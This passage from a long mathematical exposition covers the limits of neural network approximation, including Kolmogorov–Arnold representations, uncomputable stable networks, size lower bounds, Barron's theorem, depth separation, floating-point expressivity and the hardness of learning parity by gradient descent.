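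*The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) gives a simplified version of the theorem that illustrates both objections. Two inputs, such as 0.25 and 0.71, can be combined into one code, 0.2751, by interleaving their digits. This code is the sum of a function of the first input (0.2050) and a function of the second (0.0701), and it determines both inputs. We can therefore define g(0.2751) as f(0.25, 0.71), and do the same for every other code. The inner functions only encode the inputs, so g contains all the information about f. g can also be much rougher than f. The code 0.5 belongs to the point (0.5, 0), but codes just below it belong to points near (0.5, 1). If f is the second input, g drops from nearly 1 to 0 there.

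Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, argued that both difficulties disappear if the formula only has to hold approximately. Very rough functions are typically limits of smooth ones, and Kolmogorov's construction only needs functions with prescribed values on finitely many intervals, which sums of sigmoid units can supply. The approximate inner functions divide the cube into small boxes with gaps between them and send each box to its own interval on the line. The outer function then maps each interval to the target's value at one point of the corresponding box. To handle the gaps, the construction uses 2n + 1 shifted copies of the grid for n inputs. With two inputs there are five copies, and any point falls into a gap in at most two of them.

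Because this proof is direct, it also gives a bound on the number of units: nm(m + 1) in one hidden layer and m²(m + 1)ⁿ in the other, where m depends on the tolerance and on how quickly the target varies. For n = 2 and m = 10, that is 220 and 12,100 units. Kůrková acknowledged that one hidden layer was already known to be enough, but argued that the indirect proofs give little insight into how to build the network. Her bound is far from efficient, since Schmidt-Hieber notes that it implies more than mⁿ⁺⁴ weights when a number on the order of mⁿ should be enough. In the same example, that is more than a million weights compared with about a hundred.

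Kůrková answers the objection about roughness and gives an explicit construction. The construction doesn't help a learner, because it needs a value of the target function in every box, and a sample may have no points in most boxes.

Schmidt-Hieber later found a version better suited to networks. It writes the inputs in binary, doubles every digit and reads the result in base three, which leaves gaps between the codes. Distant inputs no longer get neighbouring codes, so g is continuous whenever f is. A deep ReLU network can approximate this representation efficiently, but it uses most of its layers to compute the codes.

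Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, reopened the question by making the one-variable functions trainable. Each connection carries a smooth curve with adjustable parameters, and the network can have any number of layers. However, the proposal's accuracy guarantee assumes that the target is already a composition of smooth one-variable functions. Kolmogorov's theorem doesn't supply such a composition, and by Vitushkin's result, some targets have none with only Kolmogorov's two layers. The theorem inspired the design, but whether the design suits a given problem depends on the target's structure.

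### Networks that exist but that no algorithm finds

In all the examples so far, more information about the target leads to a better network. But Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, found problems where a network with the desired accuracy exists but no algorithm can produce it, however precise the training data is.

Their problems come from imaging. A scanner takes measurements y = Ax of an unknown image x. There are fewer measurements than unknowns, so many images fit the data. A standard remedy is to choose the x that minimises the mismatch between Ax and y plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of x's entries, which favours images with many zeros. The network has to output this minimiser for each y in a finite list. Such a network exists because a network can fit any finite list. But a computer usually cannot store A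 exactly, so the training algorithm receives, for every n, approximations of A and y with errors of at most 2⁻ⁿ.

A smaller problem, adapted from *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021), shows what goes wrong. The task is to minimise x₁ + x₂, where neither number is negative and x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1. The solution is (1, 0) when δ is slightly above 0, but very close to (0, 1) when δ is slightly below 0. At δ = 0, every point on the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a solution.

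Suppose δ is 0 and an algorithm reads the coefficient 1 − δ to a million digits before answering. The same digits are consistent with a tiny positive δ and with a tiny negative one. The solutions for these are about 1.4 apart, so the answer is wrong by at least about 0.7 for one of them. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller error, and one that always answers (½, ½) matches this guarantee without reading any digits. If we exclude δ = 0, an algorithm can keep reading until the digits determine the sign of δ and then answer accurately, but there is no limit on how many digits that may take.

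Colbrook and colleagues prove that a similar pattern holds for training. For any whole numbers K ≥ 3 and L ≥ 1, there is a class of imaging problems with these properties:

- No algorithm produces a network with K correct digits for every problem in the class, and no randomised algorithm does so with probability above ½.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but there is no limit on the amount of training data it may need.
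- Some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits with only L training samples.

More computing power would not help, because the obstacle is missing information. The theorem holds even for a machine that could solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can. For each problem in the class there is a suitable network, and even a program that just prints its weights, but no single algorithm finds a suitable network for every problem in the class.

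*Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Colbrook, presents a numerical test in which two kinds of network learned from 8,000 samples with a 19 × 20 matrix. On a class of problems designed to make an error of 0.1 unattainable, their errors were 0.30 and 0.26, and improving the precision of the data from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻³⁰ made no difference. On a class designed around an error of 0.000001, their errors were 0.000003 and 0.0000015, too small to matter in most applications.

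Ordinary software can also fail on nearly tied problems. Bastounis and colleagues ran the small problem above through a standard solver in MATLAB, a common mathematical package. The default method was correct at δ = 2⁻²⁴, but at 2⁻²⁶ it reported success with an answer that was off by 1.4. A computer can store 1 − 2⁻²⁶ exactly, so the error came from the solver's tolerance settings, not from missing digits. On a related problem with stricter settings, another MATLAB routine took 23 minutes at δ = 2⁻¹⁵ and had produced nothing after 12 hours at 2⁻²⁰.

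### How far the impossibility result reaches

The theorem describes the worst case over specially designed classes, and the accuracy it rules out may be finer than anyone needs. It also concerns the minimiser, not the minimum value of the objective. In the small problem with δ = 10⁻⁹, the objective is only about 10⁻⁹ larger at the wrong corner than at the right one. Choosing the wrong corner matters if the two candidates are medical images with a lesion in different places, but not if any solution with a nearly minimal objective value will do.

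For many practical imaging problems, an algorithm does exist. Colbrook and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is roughly that A never maps two clearly different sparse images to almost the same measurements. Suitable random sampling patterns of the kind used in magnetic resonance imaging satisfy it with high probability. Their algorithm then builds a network whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the measurement noise and by how far the image is from sparse. The network is also stable, so a small change in the measurements causes only a small change in the reconstructed image. Bastounis and colleagues show that under a similar condition the limit on computable accuracy is proportional to the permitted measurement error, which explains why these methods work well in practice.

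*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for many simple classification problems, training ReLU networks of a fixed architecture gives a classifier that is either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks exist. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always approximate the loss-minimising weights of a certain shallow network. However, networks with very different weights can compute the same function, and the theorem leaves open whether an algorithm can approximate the function that the loss-minimising weights compute.

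A proof made before training cannot guarantee the accuracy of the trained network, so Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, check it after training. They consider networks that approximate solutions of differential equations, such as the heat equation, which describes how temperature spreads. If u is the true solution and v is the network's output, the distance between them is at most a known constant times the sum of v's error at the starting time and the amount by which v fails to satisfy the equation. Neither quantity involves u. Their algorithm divides space and time into cells and bounds how much the network's derivatives vary within each cell, which gives a guaranteed upper limit on the error.

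If training produces a sequence of networks that includes ever better approximations, in a strong enough sense, the algorithm eventually certifies one within any given tolerance. Its upper limit on the error is often too high, so it may reject networks that are good enough. The method works because the equation constrains the solution at every point. Labelled photographs come with no such equation, so the same check can't be used for them.

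## How large the approximating network must be

A method for finding the parameters is of little use if the network needs more units than anyone can build. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a finite number of units is enough, but it doesn't limit that number or the size of the weights. Cybenko ended the 1989 paper by asking how many units a given accuracy requires and which properties of the target function determine that number. Cybenko had only a strong suspicion that "the overwhelming majority of approximation problems will require astronomical numbers of terms", based on the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of the number of terms needed to multiply with every added input.

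Large weights can partly replace units. Suppose the target rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0.5 to 0.501, and the tolerance is 0.1. The network's output must rise by at least 0.8 over a distance of 0.001, so its slope must reach at least 800 somewhere. The slope of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is at most the sum of |cᵢwᵢ| over its units. One unit with large weights can reach this slope, and so can 800 units with weights of 1, but a network with few units and small weights cannot.

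### Grids in many dimensions

To extend the staircase to d inputs, we cut the unit cube into small cells and store one value of the target for each. With cells of side 0.1, there are 10 cells for one input and 10 billion for ten. A threshold network with two hidden layers can store these values. For ten inputs, the first layer needs 90 units, nine per input, to determine which interval each coordinate lies in. The second layer has one unit per cell, which switches on only when all ten coordinates lie in that cell's intervals, and its output weight is the stored value. If the target varies by at most 0.1 within each cell, the error is at most 0.1.

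Using a single hidden layer doesn't avoid the exponential growth in network size. Hornik and colleagues turned products of cosines into sums, but a product of ten cosines becomes a sum of 512 terms, and each additional input doubles that number. Zhao adds that rewriting each local piece in this way still leaves exponentially many pieces.

Smoothness helps. O'Dowd (2026), in *Learning Without Training*, a doctoral dissertation, describes a construction for targets with s bounded derivatives. Its error with n units is proportional to n^(−s/d), so a tolerance of ε takes about ε^(−d/s) units. For ε = 0.01, leaving out constant factors, this gives:

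| Inputs | 1 derivative | 2 derivatives | 10 derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 100 |
| 784 | 10¹⁵⁶⁸ | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹⁵⁷ |

The construction first approximates the target by a polynomial, then builds each power of the inputs from differences between nearly identical units. Those differences need very large output weights. For example, the weights must be around 10¹⁶ to get x⁵ from units whose input weights are 0.001 apart. At that size, rounding errors in double precision would be about as large as x⁵ itself.

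### Why the whole class is this expensive

Some functions in this class need a very large network, whatever construction is used. With ten inputs and cells of side 0.1, as before, there are 10 billion cells. A target function can have a pyramid in each cell that is 0 at the edges and 0.05 high at the centre, so that its slope is 1. Each pyramid can point up or down independently, so the number of possible targets is 2 to the power of 10 billion. Any two of them differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cell, so no network can be within a tolerance below 0.05 of both. Each target therefore needs its own network, and the parameters must together hold at least 10 billion bits. At 16 bits each, that is 625 million parameters. For twenty inputs, it is about 6 × 10¹⁸ parameters.

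If a function has s bounded derivatives, a bump of width δ can be only about δˢ high. Repeating the count with these lower bumps gives about ε^(−d/s) bits, the same exponent as in the construction.

Counting bits assumes that weights have limited precision. A real number has infinitely many digits, so one weight could hold an entire table. Petersen and Zech use this fact to design an activation function that needs only a single parameter. O'Dowd quotes a lower bound that also has the form ε^(−d/s) and applies to real-valued parameters too, but it assumes that the parameters vary continuously with the target. This excludes the single-parameter trick, where a slight change in the target can cause a large change in the parameter.

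A similar count supports Cybenko's suspicion. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of five bytes, so there are about 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion yes-or-no functions of them. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits holds 128 billion bits. With a fixed layout, it can therefore compute at most 2 to the power of 128 billion functions, which leaves out almost all the yes-or-no functions of five bytes.

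### Barron's theorem

These lower bounds concern the hardest members of a class, so a narrower class may be much cheaper. In 1993 Andrew Barron found one for which the number of inputs drops out of the exponent. Fourier analysis writes a function as a combination of waves, each of which varies in only one direction. Let |F(ω)| be the amplitude of the wave with frequency vector ω, and let

C = ∫ |ω| |F(ω)| dω.

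C is large if the function contains strong, rapid oscillations. Barron proved that if C is finite, then for every n some network with n sigmoid units has a mean squared error of at most (2C)²/n on the ball of radius 1.

The proof works by random sampling. For example, the function x on [0, 1] is the average of all the steps that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold between 0 and 1, because a fraction x of the thresholds lies below x. If only n of these steps are averaged, with thresholds drawn uniformly at random, the mean squared error is x(1 − x)/n at each x, which averages 1/(6n) over the interval. With 100 units the typical error is about 0.04. The evenly spaced staircase does better, with an error of at most 0.01, but the sampling error shrinks at the same rate as n grows for any number of inputs.

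For a general target, each wave can be built from steps placed along its direction. A faster wave rises and falls more often, so it needs a total step height proportional to |ω| times its amplitude. The total over all the waves is at most 2C, so the target, apart from the constant f(0), is an average of steps of height 2C or −2C. A random draw of n steps has an expected mean squared error of at most (2C)²/n, so at least one draw has an error no larger than that. As in the staircase, steep sigmoids can replace the steps.

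Zhao calculates that C is at most √(2πd) for the bell-shaped function exp(−π|x|²) of d inputs. For ten inputs, Barron's bound on the mean squared error is then about 251/n, so 2.5 million units are enough for a typical error of 0.01. For 784 inputs, about 200 million are enough. The general estimates for functions with one derivative were 10²⁰ units for ten inputs and 10¹⁵⁶⁸ for 784.

The comparison makes the theorem look somewhat stronger than it is. In ten dimensions this function is close to 0 over most of the ball, so a network that always outputs 0 already has a typical error of about 0.1. Barron's bound guarantees a smaller error only once the network has about 27,000 units. The bound also applies only to average error, so it cannot guarantee that the network gives different outputs for two particular inputs.

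### Small networks that exist and networks one can build

Barron's argument shows that a small network exists, but drawing its units from the right distribution requires knowing the target function's Fourier transform. A greedy version adds the best available unit at each step and achieves the same approximation rate. Zhao points out that finding the best unit can be a hard optimisation problem.

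O'Dowd objects to citing such bounds to justify using networks in practice, where someone has to construct the approximation from data. The dissertation compares two results for the same class of functions on a d-dimensional sphere. Every function in the class is a weighted average of the functions |x · y| over points y on the sphere, and the networks have N units of the form |x · yₖ|. One theorem proves that some network has an error of order N^(−(d+3)/(2d)), with parameters that depend on the target "in an unspecified manner". The other gives explicit formulas that need only the target's values at scattered points, but its error is of order N^(−2/d). For d = 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, again ignoring constants, the first bound gives about 1,200 units and the second 10 billion.

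The objection is fair against anyone who cites the first number as if it came with a method for building the network. But both results are upper bounds, so the objection doesn't show that building a small network from data is impossible. The explicit method also fixes the points yₖ independently of the target, while in the smaller network they can be chosen to suit it.

### What depth saves

Some functions need few units in a deep network but very many in a shallow one. The standard example, from Matus Telgarsky, starts with the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Two ReLU units compute it as 2 max(x, 0) − 4 max(x − ½, 0). Feeding the output into a second copy produces a graph with two peaks and four straight segments. A chain of k copies has k hidden layers, 2k units and 2ᵏ segments. Ten copies therefore produce 1,024 segments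 with 20 units.

A network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units has at most n corners, so it has at most n + 1 straight pieces. To stay less than ½ away from the zigzag, the network must cross the height ½ on each of the 1,024 legs, and a straight piece can cross it only once. The shallow network therefore needs at least 1,023 units. For 30 copies, the deep network uses 60 units, while the shallow one needs more than a billion.

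A few extra layers narrow the gap. The number of pieces at most adds when functions are summed but can multiply when they are composed, so a network with L hidden layers of width n has at most (2n)ᴸ pieces. For 30 copies and three hidden layers, the argument only shows that the width must be at least 512. In Telgarsky's theorem, as Zhao states it, the target becomes more complex as the depth limit L increases. For every large enough L, a ReLU network with on the order of L² layers and units can compute a function that every ReLU network with at most L layers and 2ᴸ units approximates with an average error of at least 1/32.

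The theorem proves that depth can save an exponential number of units, but its target function was constructed to produce that saving. The saving also depends on detail that may be too fine for computer arithmetic to represent. Every double-precision number between ½ and 1 is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, and a chain of 60 tents is exactly 0 at all of those numbers. At double-precision inputs in that half of the interval, the 120-unit network therefore gives the same output as a network that always outputs 0.

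### Finite precision

On a computer, inputs, weights and outputs come from finite sets of values, and the machine rounds its results. The classical theorem doesn't account for this, and rounding the weights of a good network can make its outputs badly wrong. *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2024) studies quantised networks, which store numbers in few bits, as multiples of 1/s for some whole number s. One of its examples is a network that outputs 1 when every input is 1, and −1 when every input is −1. Rounding changes its many weights of size 1/(4s) to 0 and its many weights of size 1/(2s) to 1/s, which swaps the two outputs.

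Existence therefore needs a separate proof. They show that quantised networks with ReLU, sigmoid and several other common activations can exactly reproduce every function from storable inputs to storable outputs. This holds even when every weight is 1 or −1, provided the biases can be more precise. The construction is again a lookup table, with a group of units for each possible input. Ten 8-bit inputs have about 10²⁴ possible combinations of values, and some functions need a network of about that size however it is built, because the parameters need at least as many bits as the table to represent every function.

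Most networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that for inputs between −1 and 1, such networks can match the correctly rounded value of any function, continuous or not. Even the identity works as the activation function, because rounding makes the network nonlinear. With real numbers, it would give only straight lines. In double precision, for example, the numbers just above 2⁵² are 1 apart. If x is between 0 and 1, adding 2⁵² and then subtracting it acts as a threshold unit, giving 0 for x up to ½ and 1 for larger x.

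Hwang and colleagues also prove that if an ideal classifier resists small changes to its inputs, some floating-point network makes the same predictions, and a simple calculation with intervals can verify that network's resistance. Yet on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they report accuracies above 99 per cent for ordinary networks and below 63 per cent for the best networks with verified resistance. Their proof rules out limited expressivity as the cause, so the shortfall must come from network size, training or data.

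The 2025 theorem assumed that the machine adds numbers from left to right and rounds each activation correctly. Graphics processors add in varying orders, and rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c). *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions and still proves exact representation for sigmoid, tanh, ReLU, GELU and other activations. It also shows that exact representation requires, for any two distinct inputs, some possible first-layer unit that gives them different outputs, since otherwise every network gives both the same output. Correctly rounded cosine units fail this condition in several number formats, although cosine meets the classical condition of not being a polynomial.

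Exact outputs don't guarantee sensible slopes either. Training software calculates a network's slope by multiplying numbers layer by layer, rounding at each step. In *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) prove that a network can match almost any prescribed outputs and almost any prescribed slopes at the same time. For example, a network could return the rounded value of x² for every storable x between −1 and 1 while the software calculated a slope of 0 at every point.

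### Claims about a particular network

The universal approximation theorem does not show whether a network needs a thousand units to compute a given map or more units than there are atoms in the Earth, so it cannot establish that a practical network could compute the map. An upper bound on the units needed for that map shows that a particular network is large enough if the bound is below the network's size. A lower bound for a class of functions containing the map does not show that the network is too small, because the class also contains functions that need fewer units, and the map may be one of them.

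If a short program can compute a map, there is an upper bound on the size of the network needed, because threshold units can act as logic gates. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes two units per binary digit. Each pair of units receives one digit from each number and the incoming carry. The first unit computes the next carry, switching on when at least two of these three inputs are 1. The second computes the digit of the answer, switching on when the sum of the three inputs, minus twice the new carry, is 1. If connections can skip layers, 64 units are enough, whereas a lookup table would need 2⁶⁴ rows.

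For a map such as "the reply a clever person would give to this text", nobody knows a short program or the value of Barron's C. There is therefore no useful size bound, and the theorem gives no reason to think a network of practical size is enough. The direct evidence would be a network that approximates the map well, and its size would be an upper bound on the size required.

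## Whether training finds the parameters

In practice, people approximate a map by training a network, so it matters whether training can find suitable parameters. Three obstacles can prevent this. Fitting a network to the training sample may be too hard for any efficient algorithm. An efficient algorithm may exist, but gradient descent may not be one. Or the sample may contain too little information about the target, and more computing power would not help.

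### Fitting a small network can be NP-hard

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with three threshold units, two hidden and one output. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of parameters makes the network reproduce all the yes-or-no labels on a given list of inputs, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Sutherland cites a 2021 result that it is NP-hard even to find the single ReLU unit with the smallest squared error on a sample.

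The hard part of training a single unit is deciding which examples should activate it. Once those examples are chosen, the squared error is a quadratic function of the weights and is easy to minimise. The unit is active on one side of a flat boundary. With one input, such a boundary can divide 100 examples in at most 200 ways, so an algorithm can try them all. With ten inputs there are up to about 35 trillion ways, and with 99 inputs up to 2¹⁰⁰.

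These are worst-case results. The proofs translate another hard problem into a list of training examples, which need not resemble data from any real task. The results also fix the size of the network. With one hidden unit per example, the sorting construction of Hornik and colleagues fits any 1,000 distinct points, and sorting is fast, but deciding whether three units are enough is hard. Large networks usually fit their training samples, even when the labels are random.

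A larger network does not remove every computational obstacle, though. As with the adder for 32-bit numbers, a map computed by a short program needs only a network of limited size, and Sutherland gives a limit proportional to T² for a running time of T. A cipher with a fixed key has such a program, so a fairly small network can output the first bit of the encrypted message. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient method can train a network of any size to predict that bit from examples, because doing so would reveal a weakness in the cipher.

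### A small network for parity

Gradient descent can also fail on problems that other algorithms solve quickly. The standard example is parity, where the correct output is 1 if a fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random inputs with their correct outputs but is not told which bits are in the subset.

A small ReLU network can compute any parity. Suppose there are ten bits, the subset consists of bits 2, 5 and 7, and s is the number of ones among them. Three units are enough:

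max(s, 0) − 2 max(s − 1, 0) + 2 max(s − 2, 0).

Each unit has input weight 1 on bits 2, 5 and 7 and input weight 0 on the other seven.

| s | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A subset of k bits takes k units, with output weights that continue to alternate between −2 and 2. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives a different construction with about 3d/2 units for d bits. The construction gives the wrong answer when the subset contains no ones, but adding one unit fixes that.

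The subset is also easy to find with Gaussian elimination. Let vᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the subset and 0 if not. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknowns vᵢ, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9 per cent.

Gradient descent does much worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with 10d ReLU units, far more than they needed, on randomly chosen subsets of d bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

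### Why the gradient hides the subset

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. If the answer is the parity of bits 2, 5 and 7, a learner that guesses bits 2, 5 and 8 is right half the time, and so is one that guesses three wrong bits. The error of a wrong guess therefore doesn't depend on how many of its bits are correct.

The gradient has the same problem. Write the label h(x) as 1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. Let p(x) be the network's output, and let g(x) be the slope of p(x) with respect to one parameter. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope, averaged over all inputs, is

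E[(p(x) − h(x)) g(x)] = E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)].

Only the last term depends on the hidden subset. Each of the 2ᵈ possible subsets has its own function h. These functions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, meaning that E[h²] = 1 and E[hh′] = 0 for different subsets. The numbers E[hg] are therefore the coordinates of g along perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, their squares add up to E[g²], so the average square over all subsets is only E[g²]/2ᵈ.

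Summing this over all the parameters gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved. If G² is the sum of E[g²] over the parameters, the informative part of the gradient, which depends on the subset, has a mean square of at most G²/2ᵈ. For 30 bits, its typical size is at most G/32,768. Training software estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a sampling error of up to about G/√B. Reducing that error to the size of the informative part could take a batch of about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs. For 50 bits, the informative part is at most about G/34,000,000, which is below the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

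The argument assumes only that the network's output is differentiable, so adding layers or units doesn't help. It also assumes that the subset is chosen at random. If the designer knows the subset in advance, the problem can be easy. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention a recurrent network that learns the parity of all the bits.

More informative labels can also help training without any change to the network. In another experiment, each input was a group of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. Networks that received only this label learned more slowly as k grew, and for the largest groups they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Adding the slope of each line as a label sped up training so much that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ran it for only 2,500 steps.

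Gradient descent can be slow even when the gradient points towards the answer. In a third problem, a single linear layer has to find the changes of slope in a piecewise linear curve from the curve's height at n points. The loss has no bad local minima, and each correct output combines only three neighbouring heights. Yet gradient descent needs at least on the order of n^3.5 steps, or about ten million for n = 100 if we ignore constants.

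### Parities of a few bits

If the subset contains only three of 30 bits, there are 4,060 possible subsets instead of about a billion. The same argument then bounds the mean square of the informative part of the gradient by G²/4,060, which no longer rules out learning.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary training does learn such parities. They used 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four relevant ones, and tried 15 network configurations, three loss functions, three kinds of random initial parameters and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. They set a lenient standard, which required at least 20 per cent of 25 runs at some learning rate to reach full accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. Every combination met it, except that transformers and networks with the minimum number of units needed batches of at least 16.

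For k relevant bits out of n, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, and faster than that for larger n. Algorithms that learn only from noisy averages over the data need on the order of nᵏ such averages, so gradient descent came fairly close to the best that algorithms of this type can do. Gaussian elimination is not subject to this limit, but it fails if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers have based several schemes on the belief that, with some labels wrong, the steps any algorithm needs grow as n raised to a power proportional to k.

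In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance level for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that this rise did not come from random search, though it looked that way. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, whereas some random searches would have. The time to success depended mostly on the initial parameters and much less on which examples the network saw.

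Their explanation is that the gradient favours the relevant bits from the start. Suppose there are five bits with values 1 and −1, the target is x₁x₂, and the network is a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1. If the loss is minus the label times the output, the average slope of the loss is −0.1875 for each of the weights on bits 1 and 2 and 0.0625 for each of the other three. The first step therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the rest, even though one unit cannot compute x₁x₂.

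For general n and k, this difference is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. That is 900 examples for three relevant bits out of 30, and 10¹⁸ for ten out of 100. Barak and colleagues proved that training succeeds for ReLU networks with suitable initial parameters and batches on the order of nᵏ examples. Their proof does not cover the small batches that worked in the experiments.

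### Hard targets without bad local minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a target can be hard to learn even without bad local minima, which are a common explanation for failed training. Gradient descent gets stuck at such a minimum because every small change in the parameters increases the error, although better parameters exist elsewhere. The paper studies tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines its inputs by a function that is linear in each input separately. These networks can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity.

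One result covers targets that the network can compute exactly, with the squared error measured over all inputs. In that case, a local minimum is always a global minimum if no parameters with a smaller sum of squares produce the same function. Without that condition, there can be local minima that are not global, but from any parameters with a nonzero error there is still a path to a lower error along which the error never rises.

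Training can still be extremely slow because the error surface can be almost flat. For the parity of n bits, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every parameter is ½. The slope there is zero, and a small move of length r reduces the error by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). With 64 bits and r = 0.1, the reduction is at most 10⁻³³ times the constant.

The hardness theorem concerns worst-case targets and full-batch gradient descent, which averages the gradient over all the data at every step. The result about local minima does not carry over to ordinary networks, some of which are known to have bad local minima.

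### Targets that need too many samples

The staircase example showed how two extra units can hide a large error between sample points. Restricting the targets to functions that small networks approximate well does not rule out such cases, as Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*.

They consider functions on the d-dimensional unit cube that ReLU networks with n nonzero weights approximate with a uniform error of at most n^(−α), for every n. With α = 1, for example, 100 weights are enough for an error of 0.01. They then ask how quickly the error can shrink with the number of samples m if the learner uses the best possible method, with unlimited computing time. If the networks have at most L layers, counting the output layer, with L at least 3 and weights of bounded size, the error shrinks roughly as m^(−β), where

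β = (1/d) · α/(γ + α)

and γ is L/2 rounded down. However large α is, β stays below 1/d. With ten inputs, α = 1 and L = 3, β is 1/20. Leaving out constants, an error of 0.01 then takes 10⁴⁰ samples, although a network with 100 weights achieves it. Even for very large α it takes more than 10²⁰. If the number of layers is unlimited, β is 0.

The proof hides a narrow peak between the samples. However the learner chooses m points, they leave an empty region about m^(−1/d) wide. If the target might have a peak of height h there, pointing up or down, no method can guarantee an error below h. The remaining question is how tall the peak can be while small networks still approximate the target well:

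1. The slope of the peak is about h · m^(1/d).
2. Slopes multiply from layer to layer, so a network with n weights can reach a slope of about n^γ. When n^γ is at least h · m^(1/d), the network can compute the peak exactly.
3. For smaller n, a network that always outputs 0 has an error of h, which is allowed as long as h is at most n^(−α).
4. The tallest permitted peak is the one for which n^γ = h · m^(1/d) and h = n^(−α). Solving these two equations gives h = m^(−β).

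The result is milder for average error, because a narrow peak occupies little volume. For root-mean-square error, some method achieves a rate close to m^(−1/(2+2/α)) in any number of dimensions. With α = 4, this rate gives an error of 0.01 with about 100,000 samples. But no method guarantees a rate better than m^(−3/2), however large α is. The theorem also does not show that the method it describes runs in a reasonable time.

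Polynomials have no such gap. A polynomial of degree n in d variables has about nᵈ coefficients. If these polynomials approximate a class of functions with an error of n^(−α), about nᵈ samples are enough to achieve that error. Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that networks are a poor choice when an application needs high uniform accuracy and we know only that networks approximate the target well. A target with additional known structure may need far fewer samples.

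### Experiments on smooth functions

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, had already measured such a gap. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of many widths and depths on smooth and piecewise smooth functions, usually with no more than about 1,000 random sample points. They repeated each test with 20 different samples and measured the relative root-mean-square error on a separate grid of 65,537 points for functions of one variable and 1,863,937 for functions of eight. For comparison, they fitted polynomials by compressed sensing, which looked for a combination of a few important terms among about 3,000 candidates.

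Even on very smooth functions, the networks rarely achieved more than four correct digits, while the polynomials reliably achieved six or seven. The networks did fit the sample. Training in double precision aimed for a mean squared error of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or a typical error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at the sample points. In runs that reached this goal, an error of around 10⁻⁴ on the grid must come from inputs between the sample points. The polynomials did better with the same number of samples, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference. The comparison favours the polynomials somewhat, because Adcock and Dexter used the target's true coefficients to set one of the polynomial method's parameters.

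The choice of training method had a large effect when networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units were trained on 750 points from the function log(sin(10x) + 2) + sin x. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from part of the sample, did not reach the required error on the sample within 50,000 passes through the data in any of 20 runs. The Adam optimiser reached it in fewer than 14,000 passes in all 20 runs.

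On piecewise constant functions, the networks were less accurate than on smooth ones, and their accuracy fell as the number of variables grew. They still gave rough approximations where the polynomial method failed.

Adcock and Dexter also proved what they call a practical existence theorem. For very smooth targets, there is a network architecture and a training procedure that match the accuracy of compressed sensing with the same number of samples. The network approximates the polynomials used in compressed sensing, so it has no advantage over them and fails on the same functions. The gap in the experiments therefore came from standard training, not from networks as such. Other standard methods might also do better, since the experiments used only one type of network, one loss function and one random seed for the initial parameters.

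### Convergence for very wide networks

If a network is wide enough, gradient descent provably fits the sample. Let rᵢ be the difference between the network's output and the label on example i. When the steps are very small and the loss is half the sum of the squared differences, these differences change according to

dr/dt = −Kr,

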